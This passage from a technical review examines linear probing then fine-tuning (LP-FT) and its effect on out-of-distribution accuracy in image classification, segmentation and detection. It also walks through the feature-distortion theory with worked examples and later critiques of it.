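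Both stages of LP-FT contribute on CIFAR-10. Linear probing scored 5.5 points below full fine-tuning on ID data, which suggests that the frozen features did not fit these images well. Fine-tuning from the probed head recovered all of that loss and raised accuracy on STL to 90.7%, 5.6 points above linear probing and 8.3 points above full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is tiny, full fine-tuning beat linear probing by almost 10 points, and LP-FT scored higher than both.

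LP-FT's 9.6-point average OOD gain over full fine-tuning is spread unevenly. The five OOD tests that used CLIP backbones (DomainNet and the four ImageNet variants) gained about 15 points on average, and the other five gained about 4. The gain over linear probing is just as uneven, since the two CIFAR tests account for about 60% of it. On Entity-30, Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW, LP-FT's OOD accuracy was within about a point of linear probing's, but its ID accuracy was 1.3 to 3.1 points higher.

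### Effective robustness at matched ID accuracy

To check that LP-FT raises effective robustness, not just overall accuracy, Kumar and colleagues compared models with equal ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they used earlier training checkpoints where full fine-tuning and LP-FT both had 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL, the LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one 81.8%.

In a second matched comparison, on ImageNet, both methods reached 81.7% ID accuracy, but LP-FT averaged about 12 points higher on the four OOD sets. The learning-rate differences mentioned above also apply here, as does a difference in data augmentation, discussed below.

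Kumar and colleagues also plotted OOD against ID accuracy on Living-17 for three backbones, and the line for LP-FT lay above that for full fine-tuning. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that LP-FT has higher effective robustness than full fine-tuning, at least on large shifts. Miller, Taori and their colleagues had found such gains uncommon. Linear probing also has higher effective robustness than full fine-tuning, although part of that comes from its lower ID accuracy.

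### Where LP-FT falls short

Kumar and colleagues describe LP-FT as matching or exceeding the other two methods on all ten OOD tests, but this holds only within the margin of error. On Entity-30, linear probing scored 63.2% (±1.3) and LP-FT 62.3% (±0.9).

The difference is clearer on Living-17 with CLIP backbones. Each cell again gives ID and then OOD accuracy.

| Backbone | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
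| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 94.7 / 67.3 | 94.7 / 78.6 | 95.6 / 77.0 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 97.8 / 81.5 | 97.5 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 86.1 |

With both CLIP models, LP-FT had the best ID accuracy but trailed linear probing on OOD data, by 1.6 points for the ResNet-50 and 1.5 for the ViT. It closed 86% of the OOD gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing for the ResNet-50 and 75% for the ViT. Some of the shortfall comes from stopping training at the wrong time. When Kumar and colleagues used OOD validation data to decide when to stop the ViT runs, OOD accuracy was 87.9% for LP-FT, 88.3% for linear probing and 84.4% for full fine-tuning. The difference between LP-FT and linear probing was within the margin of error. Without OOD data to choose the stopping point, LP-FT would still trail by 1.5 points on the ViT.

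FMoW is the only dataset on which LP-FT had lower ID accuracy than full fine-tuning (51.8% against 56.5%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may not have been good enough, given how low every ID score was. The OOD ranking on FMoW also depends on which data is used to choose the settings. Full fine-tuning scored 32.0% with settings chosen on ID data and 40.2% (±3.1) with settings chosen on OOD data, where linear probing scored 37.1%. So a large part of full fine-tuning's apparent weakness on these satellite images came from choosing its settings on ID data.

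In the ImageNet comparison, full fine-tuning used data augmentation (training images were cropped at random and sometimes flipped), while linear probing and LP-FT used only resized, centre-cropped images. If augmentation lowered OOD accuracy, it would explain some of the difference between the methods. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran full fine-tuning without augmentation, and it did worse on both ID and OOD data, so augmentation was not holding full fine-tuning back. This result doesn't show how LP-FT would do with augmentation.

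### Segmentation and the DeFT method

LP-FT was designed for classifiers, in which the head is a single linear layer. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or sky. Its head is a decoder, a network of several layers that turns the backbone's features into a map of labels. Researchers usually train a randomly initialised decoder and a pretrained backbone together from the first step. *Decoupled Finetuning for Domain Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (Pahk, Kwon et al., 2025) examines how this practice performs under distribution shift.

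In their main experiment, they trained on 12,403 street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested on three sets of real street photographs: Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. Scores are mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), on a scale from 0 to 100. For each class, mIoU divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages over classes.

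Their method, DeFT, begins with the segmentation equivalent of linear probing. The decoder trains for 8,000 steps on a frozen ResNet-50. The second stage, which lasts 40,000 steps, differs from LP-FT:

1. Copy the warmed-up network, so that there are two backbones, e₁ and ẽ₂, and two decoders, d̃₁ and d₂.
2. Pair them crosswise. One network joins e₁ to d̃₁, and the other joins ẽ₂ to d₂.
3. Update e₁ and d₂ by gradient descent on the training loss of their own network.
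4. Update ẽ₂ and d̃₁ without gradients, as slow-moving averages of their trained counterparts: θ̃ ← 0.9999 θ̃ + 0.0001 θ.
5. At the end, discard e₁ and d₂ and use ẽ₂ with d̃₁.

Each trained part thus learns alongside a slowly changing counterpart, and neither can adapt quickly to the other's overfitting. Pahk and colleagues describe the moving average as biased towards the initial weights, which is true early in training. By step 40,000, however, the warmed-up weights make up only about 2% of the average (0.9999^40,000), and the last 7,000 steps make up about half.

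Their ablations make it possible to separate the warm-up from the rest. All of the rows below use the ResNet-50 backbone.

| Training recipe | Mean mIoU | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training from a random decoder | 40.66 | 40.77 | 37.87 | 43.39 |
| Warm-up, then decoder only | 41.11 | 41.88 | 36.85 | 44.59 |
| Warm-up, then joint training | 42.51 | 42.32 | 40.33 | 44.88 |
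| Same, learning rate 0.003 instead of 0.01 | 45.45 | 44.87 | 42.10 | 49.38 |
| Warm-up, then joint training with averaged weights | 46.54 | 48.30 | 42.29 | 49.02 |
| DeFT | 47.91 | 50.06 | 43.17 | 50.51 |

The third row is the counterpart of LP-FT. Warming up the decoder raised the mean by 1.85 points, with gains on all three test sets. The second stage can add more. Cutting the learning rate after the warm-up gave another 2.9 points, although a further cut to 0.0001 lowered the score to 41.02. Averaging the weights gave 4.0 points, and the crosswise pairing gave 1.4 more. Most of DeFT's headline improvement therefore comes from weight averaging, and only a modest part from the idea it shares with LP-FT.

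The full method scored 47.91, 2.8 points above the best earlier method (45.09). The margin was smaller, at 0.7 points, for training on Cityscapes and testing on BDD100K and two synthetic datasets. With a Transformer backbone, DeFT averaged 55.49 against 54.25 for the strongest competing method but scored lower than it on BDD100K.

### Object detection

A detector must find each object in an image, draw a box around it and name it. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Backbone*, adapted LP-FT to this task by first training everything except the backbone, a stage they call decoder-probing, and then training the whole detector. They trained on 16,551 ordinary photographs from the Pascal dataset and tested on comics, watercolours and clip art. Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.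 Each cell gives the ID score and then the mean of the three OOD scores.

| Backbone | Frozen backbone | FT | Decoder-probing, then FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.6 / 17.4 | 50.4 / 12.8 | 52.6 / 14.3 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 40.2 / 16.0 | 53.4 / 20.8 | 55.3 / 22.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 39.7 / 14.3 | 60.6 / 17.1 | 62.3 / 19.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 49.5 / 22.6 | 62.3 / 21.9 | 62.8 / 23.1 |

The two-stage schedule beat full fine-tuning with every backbone, on both ID and OOD data. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because the schedule added a probing stage to a second stage that was as long as a complete fine-tuning run. Compared with the frozen model, the second stage raised OOD precision by 5 to 6 points with EfficientNet-B2 and ConvNeXt but lowered it by 3 points with ResNet-50. Saito and colleagues link the difference to the size of the training loss gradients on each backbone's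 weights. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights in the second stage raised the ResNet-50's OOD mean to 20.3, above the frozen model.

In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) tested a harder transfer, from colour photographs to infrared images. They adapted a detector pretrained on colour photographs to find pedestrians in infrared surveillance images, then tested it on the same kind of images with 14 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. On clean images, full fine-tuning scored 93.7 (average precision at a loose overlap threshold), LP-FT 92.2 and linear probing 91.8. Averaged over the corruptions, full fine-tuning scored 56.4, LP-FT 70.0 and linear probing 71.0.

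Full fine-tuning did much worse than LP-FT on some corruptions. It scored 0.0 under reduced contrast, against 48.9 for LP-FT, and 13.5 under snow, against 69.3. It did better on elastic distortion, which warps the image (92.4 against 89.0). In these tests, LP-FT scored about the same as a frozen backbone, 0.4 points higher on clean images and 0.9 lower on corrupted ones.

### Medical images, satellite images and small training sets

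The surgical-tool study mentioned earlier, *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos*, also tested LP-FT. LP-FT did better than full fine-tuning with one image network, ResNet-50, and worse with another, DenseNet-121. Training and test frames came from the same collection of gallbladder operations, so this is an ID result. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' ID results, where LP-FT and full fine-tuning were usually close.

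Researchers disagree about using LP-FT when labels are very scarce. *FACT* (2026), a framework for this setting, starts with linear probing and then full fine-tuning, and in a third phase uses the fine-tuned network to extract features for a lightweight model. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that training the whole network on limited data often lowers accuracy notably, even with the LP-FT schedule. The two are compatible if the second stage overfits and the third phase in *FACT* recovers some of the lost accuracy, but that is a guess.

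Much recent work on specialised images compares only a frozen backbone with full fine-tuning. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray models transferred from adult to child patients, tests linear probing, training the last block with the head, and full fine-tuning. Practitioners can still use such comparisons to judge whether a frozen backbone performs well enough to skip the second stage of LP-FT.

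Some large backbones seem to handle distribution shift well while kept frozen. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector with 100 million parameters trained on top of a frozen backbone. The detector reached state-of-the-art accuracy on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and had a pronounced lead on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object under six types of shift. In *Beyond Classification* (2026), a fine-tuned ResNet-50 had the best F1 score for finding dividing cells in familiar tissue slides. On slides from another source, a frozen backbone pretrained on pathology images had the best score (0.735 against 0.719).

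Results on satellite images were more mixed. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) tested backbones pretrained on satellite data on marking out farm fields, using ten matched random seeds for each comparison. Within a region, a frozen backbone with a trained decoder was statistically equivalent to full fine-tuning in 9 of 12 comparisons, to within 0.02 on a 0–1 scale of how well the model separates field from non-field pixels. In exploratory tests that excluded Kenya, frozen backbones did better than full fine-tuning when the model was applied to a different region. Within Kenya, full fine-tuning did better for both backbones tested.

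## Feature distortion: how an untrained head damages good features

On most of the shifted image datasets, linear probing (LP) beat full fine-tuning (FT), although both started from the same pretrained weights. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the new head, which starts from random or zero weights and has to change a great deal to become useful. Full fine-tuning updates the backbone at the same time, which changes the features mainly for inputs like those in the training data. The final head fits these changed features, so it makes errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, whose features have changed less. This uneven change is called feature distortion. Kumar and colleagues prove the effect for a small linear network and look for it in deep networks.

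### A two-layer linear network

In the linear model, the backbone is a matrix B with k rows and d columns. An input x is a list of d numbers, Bx is its list of k features, and the head v holds one weight per feature:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

Training minimises the squared error on n examples,

L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖²,

where each row of X is one training input and Y holds the labels. The true labels follow a function of the same form, y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, for in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs alike, so only the inputs shift. The combined weights of the true function are w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆.

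Pretraining gives a backbone B₀ within distance ε of B⋆, ignoring rotations of the features, which the head can undo. Both matrices have orthonormal rows. The training inputs span only an m-dimensional subspace S of the d-dimensional input space, while OOD inputs also vary in the directions perpendicular to it, S⊥. Typical values might be d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100.

With so many unseen directions, infinitely many settings of v and B fit the training data perfectly but give different predictions for inputs outside S. The setting the network reaches depends on where training starts and the path it takes. Nobody has a formula for that path, so Kumar and colleagues base their proof on quantities that stay constant along it.

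### What stays constant during training

The gradient of the loss with respect to the backbone is

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient multiplied by u is also 0, and Bu never changes. For example, if one pixel is black in every training image, the backbone weights on that pixel keep their pretrained values throughout training. The head does change, and it applies to every input, so a test image in which that pixel is bright is processed with the pretrained weights on that pixel and a changed head.

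Another constant ties the head to the backbone. With a single feature, B is one row b and v is one number. Write r for the vector of training errors. With very small training steps, the weights change at the rates

dv/dt = −2 b·(Xᵀr) and db/dt = −2v Xᵀr.

Multiplying the first equation by v gives the same result as taking the dot product of the second with b, so v² and ‖b‖² change at the same rate, and v² − ‖b‖² stays constant. With k features, the same holds for the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ. The head cannot grow unless the features grow with it, and the features can grow only along directions in the training data.

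### A worked example

Suppose that inputs have two coordinates and that the network has one feature, with pretrained backbone weights b = (0.8, 0.6). The true function has weights (0.6, 0.45), which is 0.75 times b, so the pretrained feature with a head weight of 0.75 reproduces it exactly. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, where an input of 1 has the label 0.6. On the second axis, an input of 1 should give 0.45.

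Linear probing adjusts only v. Solving 0.8v = 0.6 gives v = 0.75, which is also correct on the second axis, since 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

Full fine-tuning from v = 0 adjusts v and b₁, while b₂ stays at 0.6. Throughout training, v² − b₁² stays at −0.64. Training ends when vb₁ = 0.6, and the positive solution to these two equations is v = 0.6 and b₁ = 1. On the second axis, the network then predicts 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 instead of 0.45. Stopping earlier would not help, because v rises from 0 to 0.6 and the correct prediction on that axis requires v = 0.75.

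Other starting heads lead to other endings:

| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | First axis (true 0.60) | Second axis (true 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| −2 | −1.86 | −0.32 | 0.60 | −1.12 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 (LP-FT) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Every row fits the training data perfectly. A head that starts at −2 is too large in magnitude to pass through zero, so b₁ changes sign instead, and the prediction on the second axis has the wrong sign. A head that starts at −0.75 happens to end in the right place, because the constant depends on v² and is therefore the same for −0.75 and 0.75. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) starts its second stage at v = 0.75, where the training error is already zero, so both gradients are zero and the parameters don't change.

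### The lower bound on OOD error

Theorem 3.3 generalises the example to any number of inputs and features. At every time t during full fine-tuning,

√L_ood(t) ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ].

The left side is the root mean square error on OOD inputs. The quantities on the right are as follows.

- σ_min(Σ) measures how much OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. Σ is their second-moment matrix and σ_min its smallest eigenvalue.
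- cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) measures how much the pretrained features depend on directions missing from the training data. R₀ is the set of directions that the features read. The cosine is 0 if some combination of features reads only directions in S, and the theorem requires it to be positive. In the example it is 0.6.
- φ measures how badly the starting head v₀ is aligned with the right one: φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|.
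- ε is the error in the pretrained features, as before.

For the example with v₀ = 0 and OOD inputs that vary equally along both axes, the formula gives 0.083, while the actual error at the end of training is 0.09. The close agreement is partly luck, because the proof tracks its terms only up to constant factors. The formula shows which conditions make the error large, but it shouldn't be used as an exact lower bound.

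The proof assumes that the OOD error is small at some time t and works back to the starting head:

1. Features along S⊥ have not changed. To be accurate there, the head must work with the original features, which forces v to be close to v⋆.
2. If v is close to v⋆ and the whole function is nearly right, Bᵀv⋆ must still be close to B₀ᵀv⋆. So the backbone can't have changed much in the way that matters.
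3. Multiplying the constant vvᵀ − BBᵀ by v⋆ on both sides gives (v₀ᵀv⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖² at the start and (vᵀv⋆)² − ‖Bᵀv⋆‖² at time t. By steps 1 and 2, these can be equal only if (v₀ᵀv⋆)² is close to (v⋆ᵀv⋆)², which means that φ was small from the start.

A zero head has φ = ‖v⋆‖², which is not small. A random head is very unlikely to have a φ near zero, whatever the variance of its weights, because v₀ᵀv⋆ would have to be close to one particular value. The OOD error therefore stays large throughout training.

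The term −ε makes the bound weaker as the features get worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Kumar and colleagues kept it because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could in principle cancel, though they consider this very unlikely. The term also limits where the theorem applies. With a zero head, ‖w⋆‖ = 1 and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the bracket is positive only if ε is below about 0.0055, even at the most favourable angle, whereas ε can be as large as 2. For a wide network with decent features, the inequality therefore gives no information, and the evidence for distortion has to come from experiments.

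The theorem also guarantees an error in only some of the unseen directions. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest in the bound, which would mean errors in every unseen direction, but their proof requires the largest.

### Linear probing and LP-FT in the same model

Theorem 3.5 compares the two basic methods. It assumes that the training inputs fill S, and that the true feature directions R⋆ overlap with both S and S⊥. (If S is a random subspace, this holds with probability 1.) Then, as the pretrained backbone B₀ approaches B⋆,

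L_ood(LP) / L_ood(FT at time t) → 0,

in probability, even if t is the best moment in the whole fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning's error stays above a fixed floor, by Theorem 3.3, while the root mean square error of linear probing is at most proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality grows as the overlap between the features and S shrinks. This makes sense, because a head can't learn the right weight for a feature that hardly varies in the training data.

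For training inputs with a Gaussian distribution, linear probing beats fine-tuning once ε falls below a threshold proportional to

cos θ_max(R⋆, S⊥) · cos² θ_max(R⋆, S) / (√k · log n),

for a fixed probability of failure. So the features have to be better when there are more of them, or when they overlap less with either the seen or the unseen directions.

On ID data, however, fine-tuning does better. If there are enough training examples to cover S and no head on B₀ reproduces the true function exactly, linear probing has a positive ID error, whereas fine-tuning can adjust the features until the error is zero (Proposition 3.6). *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) had already shown that freezing the first layer of a deep linear network after pretraining can harm its performance on the new task. Together, the two theorems and the proposition match the pattern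 on images, where fine-tuning was usually better on ID data and linear probing on large shifts.

Proposition 3.7 is the only formal result for LP-FT. If the pretrained features are perfect, full fine-tuning from a random head has positive OOD error at all times, while LP-FT always has zero OOD error. But linear probing alone already has zero error in this case, and the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing, as in the last row of the worked example. The proposition therefore gives no reason to run the second stage. Kumar and colleagues call the proposition a first cut, and they could not find an upper bound on LP-FT's OOD error for imperfect features, which is the case that matters in practice.

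A slightly larger example suggests what happens with imperfect features, although it proves nothing in general. Let the inputs have three coordinates, and let training cover the first two equally. The pretrained weights are b = (0.8, 0.4, 0.6), and the true weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0.45), so no single v makes vb correct on both training axes. Solving the equations as before gives:

| Method | First axis | Second axis | Third axis (unseen) |
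|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Linear probing | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LP-FT | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

LP-FT removes the training error and leaves the third axis almost unchanged from linear probing (0.482 against 0.480). After probing, the gradient on v is exactly zero, since probing has already found the best v for these features. The gradient on b is proportional to the remaining error, which is small. The second stage therefore makes small corrections to the features and barely changes the head. This matches the results on several image datasets, where LP-FT had about the same OOD accuracy as linear probing and higher ID accuracy. This mechanism also suggests that the protection should fail when the probed head leaves a large error, because the second stage then has large corrections to make.

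### Feature movement in trained networks

To test the theory on deep networks, Kumar and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each held-out image's features before and after training. If distortion occurs, ID features should move further than OOD features, and LP-FT should move both much less than full fine-tuning does.

| Dataset | FT, ID | FT, OOD | LP-FT, ID | LP-FT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
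| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| DomainNet | 2.076 | 1.600 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 0.0057 | 0.0054 |

In-distribution (ID) features moved further than out-of-distribution features in nine of ten comparisons, which covered two methods on five datasets, counting CIFAR-10. The exception was full fine-tuning on FMoW, where the features of African and European images moved further than those of North American images.

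The gap between ID and OOD movement is modest. On Living-17, OOD features moved 89% as far as ID features. In the linear model, features along unseen directions do not move at all, but real photographs of polar bears and black bears share most visual properties, so fine-tuning on one also changes the features of the other. The measurement is a single average distance, so it can't show whether the difference in movement causes the errors.

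LP-FT reduces feature movement far more. Features moved about 17 times less than under full fine-tuning on Living-17, 8 times less on FMoW and about 1,000 times less on DomainNet. The lower learning rates in the second stage of LP-FT probably account for some of this reduction.

Theorem 3.3 holds at every moment of training, so stopping earlier should not fix full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues tested this by choosing settings on the OOD test data. Linear probing still averaged 67.1% over the ten OOD sets, against 61.3% for full fine-tuning. It led by 20 points on DomainNet, 5 on Entity-30 and 4 on Living-17, but by only half a point on STL (86.5% against 86.0%). Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and FMoW. The first two are near-copies of the training distribution, where the theory gives linear probing no advantage. FMoW has a large shift, so the prediction failed there,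 as it did for feature movement.

### Good features and a large shift

In the theory, linear probing outperforms full fine-tuning on OOD data only if the pretrained features are good and the OOD inputs differ a lot from the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues also compared the two methods with each condition violated.

For the first condition, they replaced the MoCo-v2 backbone with a MoCo-v1 checkpoint that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. On Living-17, full fine-tuning then scored 96% on ID data and 71% on OOD data, while linear probing scored 92% and 66%. With MoCo-v2, linear probing had been about 4 points ahead on OOD data. For the second condition, they used CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is tiny. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing there, and also on ImageNetV2, by 71.5% to 69.7%.

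These tests support the theory, but it is hard to apply in advance because nobody can measure ε for a deep network, where B⋆ is unknown. As a rough substitute, Kumar and colleagues check whether linear probing reaches at least a reasonable ID accuracy. They suspect that the FMoW features were poor, which would account for the exceptions above, but they did not test this separately.

DomainNet has the largest gap, but it fits the theory less well than the size of that gap suggests. Linear probing also beat full fine-tuning on ID data, contrary to Proposition 3.6. The small training set may explain this, because the proposition assumes enough examples to cover the ID distribution. New sketches may well contain directions that the training set lacks, in which case distortion would also harm ID accuracy.

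Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated three of these experiments with the same types of backbone. They measured distortion with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares how two networks arrange the same inputs and equals 1 when the arrangements match. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over each dataset's OOD sets, and the CKA between adapted and pretrained features on ID data.

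| Dataset | LP, OOD | FT, OOD | LP-FT, OOD | FT, CKA | LP-FT, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Living-17 | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The results on DomainNet and Living-17 matched the theory. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning changed the features most and still had the best average OOD accuracy. It beat linear probing on both OOD sets, including STL, where Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite. The two groups tuned their methods separately, and the ranking on STL seems sensitive to tuning. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the photographs used to pretrain the backbone, so the features may have to change a lot.

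How much the features changed was also a poor guide to accuracy when Trivedi and colleagues altered only the probing stage. In one variant, they trained the probe to give stable answers when its input features were slightly perturbed. This raised the average OOD accuracy of LP-FT on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 89.0%, although the features changed by about the same amount (CKA similarity stayed at 0.78 to 0.79). They also needed very small learning rates (between 0.0000003 and 0.00001) and frozen batch-normalisation settings to get acceptable results from LP-FT, so a good starting head was not enough to keep the network near the probed solution.

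"A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias" proposes a second cause of poor generalisation, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label. To test this, the researchers joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit that matched its class in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples. The photograph determined the true label. They then tested on STL photographs with randomly chosen digits, so a network that relied on the digits would fail.

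| Match between digit and class in training | LP | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

Full fine-tuning came to depend on the digits, while linear probing mostly did not. LP-FT did best when 5% of the digits were misleading, but its fine-tuning stage slightly lowered accuracy when the digits were always or almost always right. The link between digits and labels is a spurious correlation, which differs from the covariate shifts in the theory, and both explanations can be true. For ordinary datasets such as DomainNet, it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss comes from each.

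### Networks with nonlinear units and missing features

A linear model leaves out much of what fine-tuning does in practice, including learning features that pretraining did not supply. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that most existing theories use dense linear networks with one output. These networks favour the same solutions whether their features change a lot or hardly at all during training, so they are poorly suited to studying when changing the features helps.

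Their own model is a diagonal linear network, in which each hidden unit reads one input coordinate. After pretraining they reset every head weight to the same size, γ. They then prove that fine-tuning selects, among all solutions that fit the new data, the one with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for using coordinate i falls as the following quantity rises:

k_i = (2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β̂_i/c)²)) + γ²)².

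Here β̂_i is the weight that pretraining gave to coordinate i, c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, and λ describes how that size was divided between the layers. Coordinates that mattered in pretraining have a larger k_i, so fine-tuning reuses them more readily. The head adds the same γ² to every coordinate. If γ is large, it outweighs the differences between coordinates, and fine-tuning proceeds as if pretraining had given no information about which ones matter. An oversized new head is therefore harmful here too, for a somewhat different reason than in Kumar and colleagues' proof. The formula concerns error on fresh data from the new task and doesn't cover distribution shift. Anguita and colleagues found that the same initialisation settings affected generalisation in ResNets on small images and in Transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

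*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact training dynamics for two-layer linear networks with different values of the constant that couples head and features. An appendix examines how resetting this constant after pretraining affects fine-tuning on new data. The reset rescales the two layers but keeps the directions learned in pretraining.

All the proofs by Kumar and colleagues assume infinitely small training steps, so an excessive learning rate doesn't cause the distortion in their model. Large steps can add further damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports experiments on a diagonal network whose pretraining and fine-tuning tasks shared only some of their features. With large learning rates, the network forgot much of what it had learned about features the new task did not need. It forgot more the longer it spent in regions where the loss curved steeply.

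*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to LP-FT. A ReLU unit outputs wᵀx if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In the paper's model, the target function is the sum of m + 1 such units. Pretraining has learned m of them exactly, and a spare unit with tiny random weights has to learn the missing one.

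Linear probing can't find the right head in this setting, even with unlimited data. Each of the m pretrained units should have an output weight of 1, but probing sets the weights too high to make up for the missing unit. For 20 pretrained units with perpendicular directions, Boursier and Flammarion's formulas give weights about 4% too large. In the second stage of LP-FT, the network learns the missing feature and the output weights must fall, and the pretrained features shift while this happens. They conclude that LP-FT delays feature distortion but does not prevent it.

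In their simulation, inputs had 500 coordinates, the network had 20 pretrained units and one spare, and there were 4,000 training examples. They measured distortion by refitting the head to the old task and recording the error. LP-FT and full fine-tuning ended with similar distortion. The test loss of LP-FT was lowest at epoch 160, before the network had properly learned the missing feature, and then rose as training continued to epoch 5,000. By the end, the network had partly learned the missing feature but damaged the old ones in the process. Very small changes to the pretrained units were enough to worsen the predictions, even when the units' cosine similarity to their original directions was still 0.997.

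Training the backbone 1,000 times more slowly than the head also kept the distortion low in the same simulation, as did penalising movement away from the pretrained backbone weights. For the first method, Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit of an infinitely faster head, the spare unit finds the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to d, however many features pretraining supplied. The proof assumes perpendicular features and an input dimension much larger than m². Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples.

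The simulation starts from features that are exactly right, which favours any method that leaves them unchanged, so another version used real pretraining. A network of 100 units first learned a task built from 20 features. The new task kept 10 of these and added one. Full fine-tuning and LP-FT both distorted the features again, but LP-FT distorted them less, which is closer to what Kumar and colleagues reported for images. The test data in all of these simulations came from the same distribution as the training data, so the simulations show that LP-FT can damage features but don't measure how much this hurts performance under a shift.

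## What the probing stage does to the head

In Kumar and colleagues' linear theory, linear probing (LP) helps because it points the head in the right direction before the backbone starts to change. But probing also makes the head many times larger, leaves some training error for fine-tuning to remove, and determines which features the head uses. Later researchers found that all of these affect how fine-tuning changes the backbone.

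### Head size and the neural tangent kernel

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, study the size of the head using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. If training on one film review also raises the score of a second, the kernel between the two is large. The analysis computes the kernel from gradients at the start of training and treats it as constant, which is a good approximation only while the weights stay close to their initial values.

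Write the classifier as f(x) = V g(x) + b, where g(x) stands for the features, b is a bias and V has one row of weights per class. A subscript 0 marks values at the start of fine-tuning. The kernel between a test input x and a training input xᵢ has two parts, P + F:

P(x, xᵢ) = (g₀(x) · g₀(xᵢ) + 1) I

F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ.

P is the effect of training the head, F is the effect of training the backbone, and I is the identity matrix. K is the backbone's kernel, which measures how much a step on xᵢ changes the features of x. The head V₀ converts that change into a change in output. Only P is active during probing, and both P and F are active during full fine-tuning (FT).

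One gradient step on the whole training set, with learning rate η, changes the output and the features by

Δf(x) = η Σᵢ (P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)) δᵢ

Δg(x) = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the error on example i, the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. With two classes, if the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7, then δᵢ = (0.3, −0.3). In a linear backbone, K(x, xᵢ) is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, so the features of an input perpendicular to all the training data do not change. Kumar and colleagues built their proof on this result.

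Probing makes the errors δᵢ smaller, which reduces the change in the features. V₀ multiplies the feature change, so for given errors a larger head changes the features more. But the output grows with the square of the head's size, because V₀ appears twice in F and only once in the formula for the features.

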